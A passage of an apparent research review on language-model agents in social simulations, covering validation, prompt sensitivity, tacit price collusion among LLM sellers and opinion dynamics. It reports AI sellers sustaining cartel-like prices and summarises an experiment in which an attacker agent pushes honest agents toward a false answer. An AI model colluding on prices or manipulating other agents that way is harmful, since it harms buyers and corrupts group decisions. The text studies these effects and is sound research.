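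### Language models as simulated people

Some researchers see this knowledge as an advantage. If language models have absorbed how people talk and make decisions, they might stand in for people in simulations of society. Social scientists have long complained that agent-based models reduce people to a few if-then rules. Language-model agents can remember, argue and hold a conversation without anyone programming each ability separately.

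Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, are sceptical, but they describe one possible advantage of language-model agents beyond realistic conversation. Starlings form a flock without any concept of a flock, whereas people notice the patterns they form, name them and turn them into institutions, which then influence what people do. Agents that use language might be able to represent this process, which simple rules leave out.

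Their main concern is validation, meaning evidence that a simulation represents the real system well enough for its purpose. They reviewed 35 studies in which interacting language-model agents represented people. Subjective validation was the only main method in 22 of them, and 15 of those used no other method at all. Typically, the researchers, paid volunteers or another language model judged whether the behaviour seemed believable, or the researchers pointed out that it resembled a familiar social pattern. Most of the studies based their conclusions on a single run, although the same prompt can produce different answers each time.

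More rigorous comparisons of language models with people often found differences. The models wrote longer and more polite messages. In one simulation of Reddit, agents followed a comment's first like or dislike more strongly than people do. This could matter a great deal in a group, because each agent that follows gives the next one more reason to follow.

Larooij and Törnberg also object that many studies validate the wrong thing. A simulation of social media is usually meant to show how a platform's design affects its users, and that effect depends on when users respond and to whom. Comparing the vocabulary of simulated and real posts doesn't test this. They add that models tend to stereotype social groups, and may reproduce a historical event from their training text when the researcher believes the simulation generated it.

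On one account, an agent-based model can contribute to social science in two ways. It can match a particular society closely, or it can be simple enough to show how a general mechanism works, as Schelling's model does. Language-model agents are hard to calibrate against real individuals, which is a strong objection to the first use. They are also complex, but this is a weaker objection to the second use than it looks, because a complicated agent can behave simply in a narrow task. De Marzo and colleagues, for example, tested ten models and described how nearly all of them responded to a majority using one formula, with a single number for each model.

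The review covers work up to March 2025 and describes the field as experimental. A revised version, published in *Artificial Intelligence Review* in 2026, calls validation "the central challenge" for such simulations in its title. Other researchers have since argued that realism is not enough. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for checks on whether a result survives reasonable changes to the simulation. Ye and colleagues carried out such checks.

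Testing agents one at a time can be misleading. When a GPT-5.2 agent played against four fixed strategies, switching from the plain to the descriptive format changed its cooperation rate by 27 points on average. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, the same switch changed it by 75 points. If one agent cooperates a little less, the other responds, and the difference grows. Claude and Gemini agents also showed a larger effect when they played each other, but for DeepSeek agents the effect was about 9 points smaller than against fixed strategies.

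In a second simulation, 100 agents with fixed opinions posted and replied on a social network. Ye and colleagues measured how strongly the agents' interactions were sorted by opinion, on a scale where 1 would mean complete sorting. Writing the agents' descriptions as prose instead of bullet points changed this measure by 0.194 with GPT-5.2 and by 0.002 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Researchers who studied echo chambers using only GPT-5.2 and one format could therefore mistake an effect of the format for a social process.

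Researchers who study AI agents for their own sake don't have to show that the agents resemble people. If a firm sets its prices with a certain model, running that model in a simulated market is closer to testing the real seller than to imitating one. The researchers still have to vary the wording and layout of the prompt, because the firm's prompt probably differs from theirs.

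## What would it take to explain collusion among AI agents?

When researchers study language-model sellers for their own sake, the simulation contains the sellers themselves. Any run that ends in high prices therefore meets Epstein's requirement, because the models, prompts and market rules produced the pattern. Schelling had to think of a rule for his residents before he could grow a segregated row, but a researcher can write a prompt and start a market without a theory of why sellers keep prices high, and may still have none when the run ends. As *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) points out, a language model interprets a description instead of executing a fixed rule, so the researcher doesn't know what rule it follows.

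Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, produced the same high price with two kinds of training. They used reinforcement learning to train a very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, as a seller in the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues. Some sellers trained against a program that copied their last price, and others against a program that undercut them. Each trained seller then faced a copy of itself. Both kinds of pair charged slightly more than the cartel price and had a profit gain of 0.96.

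The researchers then forced one seller in each pair to cut its price. In the first kind of pair, the other seller did not respond, and the cut was profitable. In the second kind, the other seller matched the cut in full. The seller that did not respond had learned not to undercut because its training partner always matched its cuts, but it had never learned to match a rival's cuts itself. Even the sellers that matched cuts punished them only weakly. A 10 percent cut lost money in only four of nine training runs, and cuts of up to 5 percent were still profitable.

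### Three things to explain

An explanation of collusion might concern the sellers in an experiment, the AI sellers that firms use, or human cartels. Explaining the behavior of sellers in an experiment means finding out why these models, with these prompts, charged 1.80 instead of 1.47. Researchers can copy the agents, return them to an earlier round and change one thing at a time. Keppo and colleagues say that their experiments do not identify how their agents collude. But researchers can find out that a price depends on the record of a rival's prices without knowing what the model computes from that record.

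To explain prices in a real market, researchers also need to know which model, prompt and data each firm uses, what its costs are, and how often a person overrides the software. Keppo and colleagues note that firms began using language models for pricing too recently for much public data to exist. The most useful evidence would come from a change that affects some firms and not others. For example, the US Department of Justice's settlement with RealPage, which supplies rent-setting software, targeted the use of competitors' private data. If such data kept rents high, rents should fall where the software loses access to it, compared with similar places where nothing changed. Researchers could make the same comparison for sellers that use language models to set prices, ideally after using laboratory runs to predict how far prices would fall.

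Explaining human collusion requires evidence about people. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's example of two sticks marked with logarithmic scales. Sliding one along the other multiplies numbers correctly, but most people don't multiply that way. A language model that has read about cartels might likewise set the same prices as a cartel without reasoning anything like its members. Researchers would have to put people in the same market as the models, force the same price cuts, compare the responses, and check the results against the records of real cartels.

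### Four possible causes

Two language-model sellers that cannot exchange messages might both charge 1.80 round after round for several reasons. Each may have learned that the other punishes price cuts. They may have stopped trying other prices before discovering that undercutting is profitable. They may be following a pricing habit from their training, such as starting with a high price or adding a round number to cost, regardless of what the rival does. Or they may be copies of the same model that reason the same way from nearly identical records.

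Being identical explains why the agents' prices match, but not why those prices are high. It could explain both if each agent assumes the other will choose the same price it does, because the cartel price is then the best choice for both.

The table lists the predictions that follow from each cause. "Tested" means that an experiment with language-model sellers has checked the prediction, whether or not it came true. The other predictions are inferences from how each cause would work.

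| Change | Learned punishment | Incomplete search | Habits from training | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force one seller to undercut once | Rival's response makes the cut unprofitable (tested) | Cut pays, and the seller starts undercutting by choice | Rival hardly responds, and the old price returns (tested) | Prices stop matching, because the records now differ |
| Replace one seller with a fresh copy | Remaining seller punishes the newcomer's cuts until the price recovers | Newcomer restarts the search, and the price may settle elsewhere | Newcomer opens at the model's usual price (tested) | Prices match less until the records are alike again |
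| Wipe both memories | Prices fall until the sellers relearn the threat (tested) | Search starts again and may stop elsewhere | Usual opening price returns at once (tested) | Prices match from the first round |
| Describe the market in unfamiliar terms | Price stays the same relative to cost (tested) | Price depends on where the new search starts | Price changes relative to cost (tested) | Both prices change together |
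| Mix different models | High price lasts if each model punishes the other's cuts | High price lasts unless one model keeps trying new prices (tested) | Each model keeps to its own price level (tested) | Prices stop matching (tested) |

### Forced price cuts

To test for punishment, Tran and Yu copy a running market, including the sellers' records and the random numbers that will affect their next answers. They force a seller in one copy to cut its price by 10 percent for a round and leave the other copy alone. The difference between the copies shows how the rival responds to the cut. Tran and Yu cannot fully control the random numbers for models that run on a company's own servers, so the comparison is noisier for those models.

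Lowering a price after a rival's cut does not prove punishment, because a seller that only maximises its current profit would also lower its price, by 29 to 44 percent of the size of the cut. Of nine sellers that ran on a prompt without extra training, only GPT-5.2 with the set-up of Fish and colleagues clearly responded more strongly than that, matching the cut in full. OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-20b, with the same set-up, lowered its price by 23 percent of the cut, and Qwen3-8B lowered its price by 9 percent.

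Under the demand formula, whether undercutting is profitable depends on how much of the price cut the rival matches. If two sellers charge 1.80 and one drops to 1.62 for a round, it earns 0.037 more. Suppose it then returns to 1.80 while its rival lowers its price for one round. If the rival matches the whole cut, the first seller loses 0.098, which is more than it gained. If the rival matches only 23 percent of the cut, the first seller loses 0.022, so undercutting was still profitable.

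GPT-5.2 sellers can therefore respond strongly enough to deter a price cut. The price responses in the original GPT-4 runs were too small to show this. It is less clear that deterrence kept the GPT-5.2 sellers' prices high. Only two of the eight GPT-5.2 markets reached a cartel-like outcome. The average price was about 2.03, above the cartel price, and the profit gain was only 0.27. Tran and Yu could not establish whether the forced cuts were profitable.

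Matching a cut could also be a habit the model learned from its training text, since "match your competitor" is common business advice. Tran and Yu count any response that deters a cut as enforcement, whatever rule produces it. That definition is sensible for deciding whether a cartel would hold, but it doesn't separate two of the four causes. This ambiguity supports the argument in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) that researchers should study how a model's prior knowledge interacts with its situation.

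Making sellers impatient is one way to test whether they match prices out of habit or because they fear punishment, and *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) includes this test among its criteria for tacit collusion. If sellers are told to ignore the future, fear of punishment should no longer hold the price in place, but habitual price matching should continue.

By this test, the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek sellers of Keppo and colleagues look strategic, because their price fell almost exactly to the competitive level when they were impatient. The results with GPT-5-mini were stranger. Two patient sellers charged 2.31, a price so high that their profit gain was only about 0.14. Two impatient sellers charged 1.05, barely above their cost of 1. Under the demand formula, the most profitable markup in a single round is always more than 0.25, so a seller maximising its current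 profit would charge more than 1.25. When Keppo and colleagues told patient sellers to avoid collusion, the price was nearly the same, at 1.04. GPT-5-mini may have taken both instructions as a cue to charge low prices. A fall in price among impatient sellers is therefore good evidence of a threat only if the price stops near the competitive level.

### New units, new partners and other models

Expressing every price and cost in a currency unit worth a tenth as much multiplies the numbers by ten but changes nothing else about the market. Sellers that respond to profits should therefore charge the same price relative to cost. Tran and Yu measured prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the cartel price. After the change, the Qwen3-8B sellers' price fell from 1.86 to 0.98, so it depended partly on the size of the numbers in the prompt. The price charged by the trained seller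 that matched price cuts fell from 1.16 to 0.83, which is still fairly close to the cartel price.

Someone who tested Qwen3-8B only with the larger numbers would have found an almost perfect cartel price. Changing the currency also disguises the task only slightly, because the prompt still describes a market. A harder test would describe the same payoffs without mentioning prices or competitors.

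Cahyono ran a small pilot with GPT-6-Luna sellers, using the profit prompt of Fish and colleagues. After 30 rounds, prices in three of five markets had settled in a band from 1.70 to about 2.31. When both sellers stayed for ten more rounds in each of these three markets, prices remained in the band in all 30 rounds. When a fresh copy replaced one seller, both prices were in the band in 9 of 30 rounds, and when fresh copies replaced both, in only 1 of 30. But prices left the band by rising, because the fresh sellers opened near the price ceiling mentioned in their prompt.

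If a threat that the sellers had learned from each other had initially raised the price, wiping their memories should have lowered it. Instead, they charged even more after the wipe. This suggests that the sellers tend to start with a high price, then lower it but stop before they reach the competitive price. A threat might still have helped to stop the fall, but ten rounds in three markets are too few to tell.

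Lee's mixed markets fit the same account. The mixture of Gemini and Claude was the most profitable, so prices can stay high without identical sellers. Models also kept their own tendencies when mixed. DeepSeek sellers earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Lee compares this to price leadership, in which one firm holds a high price and others profit by charging slightly less. The unsettled markets with GPT sellers also fit the account if high prices depend on every seller ending the search.

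Incomplete search can also happen during training. The small sellers that Tran and Yu trained would have earned more by starting a price war harsh enough to deter the rival that kept undercutting. None learned to do this, because they hardly ever tried it. When the researchers forced the sellers into price wars during training, they learned to wage them, but in three of four runs they did so mostly in the situations where they had been forced to.

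### Replacing the agents with a simpler model

If a simple rule can replace a language model and still predict the outcome, it helps show which details matter. Tran and Yu found such a rule for small language-model sellers that had trained only against copies of themselves: charge cost plus 0.50. When cost is 1, the rule gives a price of 1.50, which looks like ordinary competition because the competitive price is 1.47. When all amounts are multiplied by ten, cost is 10 and the rule gives 10.50, well below the competitive price of 14.73. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the cartel price, 10.50 is −0.94, exactly what Tran and Yu measured. The sellers had learned a fixed markup that happened to be close to the competitive one at the original prices.

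Researchers have done more of this work on opinions than on prices. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) uses the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists developed for human groups. Each agent has an opinion between 0 and 1, for example how strongly it believes that option A is correct. In every round it mixes its first opinion with the opinions it currently hears:

$$x_i(t+1) = s_i\,x_i(0) + (1-s_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

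Here $s_i$ is the agent's stubbornness, and $w_{ij}$ is the share of its attention it gives to agent $j$, where $j$ can be the agent itself. With no stubbornness, this becomes the older DeGroot model, in which agents only average opinions. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that language-model agents do not reach the consensus the DeGroot model predicts.

In the *Stubborn Neighbors* experiment, groups of language-model agents discussed a question for ten rounds while an attacker argued for a false answer. The honest agents moved toward the false answer. The researchers first fitted the formula to the whole discussion. In a harder test, they fitted it to the early rounds only and used it to predict the later ones. In the examples shown, it predicted the honest agents' later opinions well but not perfectly, which suggests that the weights shifted somewhat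 during the discussion.

Suppose an honest agent starts with a belief of 0.2 in the false answer and has a stubbornness of 0.2. It divides the rest of its attention equally between itself and an attacker whose opinion is always 1. Its next opinion is

$$x(t+1) = 0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.4\,x(t) + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.44 + 0.4\,x(t)$$

so its belief rises to 0.52, then 0.65, then 0.70, and levels off at 0.73. Anyone who knows the first three opinions can work out the weights and predict the rest. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to a finished discussion, such as the one in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), because the later rounds could have proved the formula wrong.

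For the naming game, *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) replaces each agent with a table that lists, for every possible memory, how likely a language model is to say each of two words. An agent that remembers five encounters can have only 1,365 different memories, few enough to list. Groups of these simulated agents behaved much like groups of real ones, so the researchers could run them for up to 100,000 rounds on many networks, which would have cost too much with language models.

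The table explains the group's behaviour through the behaviour of its members, but not why a member prefers one word after a certain history. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) uses a much simpler model to examine whether a group's choice comes from chance or bias. It finds that a weak bias has less influence on which word wins when agents adapt more strongly to what they hear.

According to *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026), researchers have rarely fitted formal opinion models to language-model agents, and no earlier study had compared several formulas across several language models under the same conditions.

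### Does a simple model explain anything?

A sceptic could object that the opinion formula merely redescribes the discussion. Its weights summarise how far each agent moved, but they don't explain why a language model would hold on to its first opinion. Zhao and colleagues call a model "phenomenal" if it reproduces a pattern without representing what causes it, and they warn against using one to work out what would happen under new conditions. They point out that a barometer can predict the weather, but its reading doesn't cause the weather.

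The obvious reply is that an explanation should predict what happens when somebody intervenes. The opinion example shows why predicting later rounds is not enough. Suppose the agent is drawn back toward a hidden anchor of 0.6 instead of its first opinion of 0.2. It gives the anchor a weight of 0.4, itself 0.4 and the attacker 0.2. Its next opinion is then

$$x(t+1) = 0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.4\,x(t) + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.44 + 0.4\,x(t)$$

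which is the same equation as before. Both models predict every round of the discussion perfectly, so no amount of further data from it could tell them apart. But if the researcher replaces the attacker with an honest agent whose opinion is always 0, the first model predicts that the belief will fall to 0.07, and the second that it will settle at 0.40.

Something like the hidden anchor seems to exist. The Friedkin–Johnsen model implies that a group's opinions never leave their starting range. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that this holds only for families of language models whose anchor matches their first opinion. In other families, belief in the correct answer moved outside the starting range. A developer who relied on the Friedkin–Johnsen model would misjudge how removing an attacker affects those families.

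The reply to the sceptic is correct but incomplete, because it also matters what the researcher intervenes on. Craver's two sticks correctly predict a person's answer to any new multiplication problem, so they pass every test that changes only the numbers. They would not predict what happens if someone interrupts the person halfway, or which mistakes the person makes most often. Changing a rival's price is like changing the numbers, whereas wiping a seller's memory or rewriting its prompt changes how the seller arrives at its own price. A model that also predicts the results of these changes explains more.

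The markup rule correctly predicts both the price in a new currency and the lack of any response to a forced price cut, but it doesn't explain why the sellers learned the rule. Tran and Yu suggest that a copy of the same seller never undercuts systematically, so training against copies gives a seller no reason to take its rival's price into account. They tested this by changing the training partner, and sellers trained against an undercutting rival learned to match its cuts. Researchers outside OpenAI cannot retrain GPT-5.2 from the beginning to run the same kind of test. They can find out when it matches a price cut, but finding out which part of its training led it to do so would be much harder.
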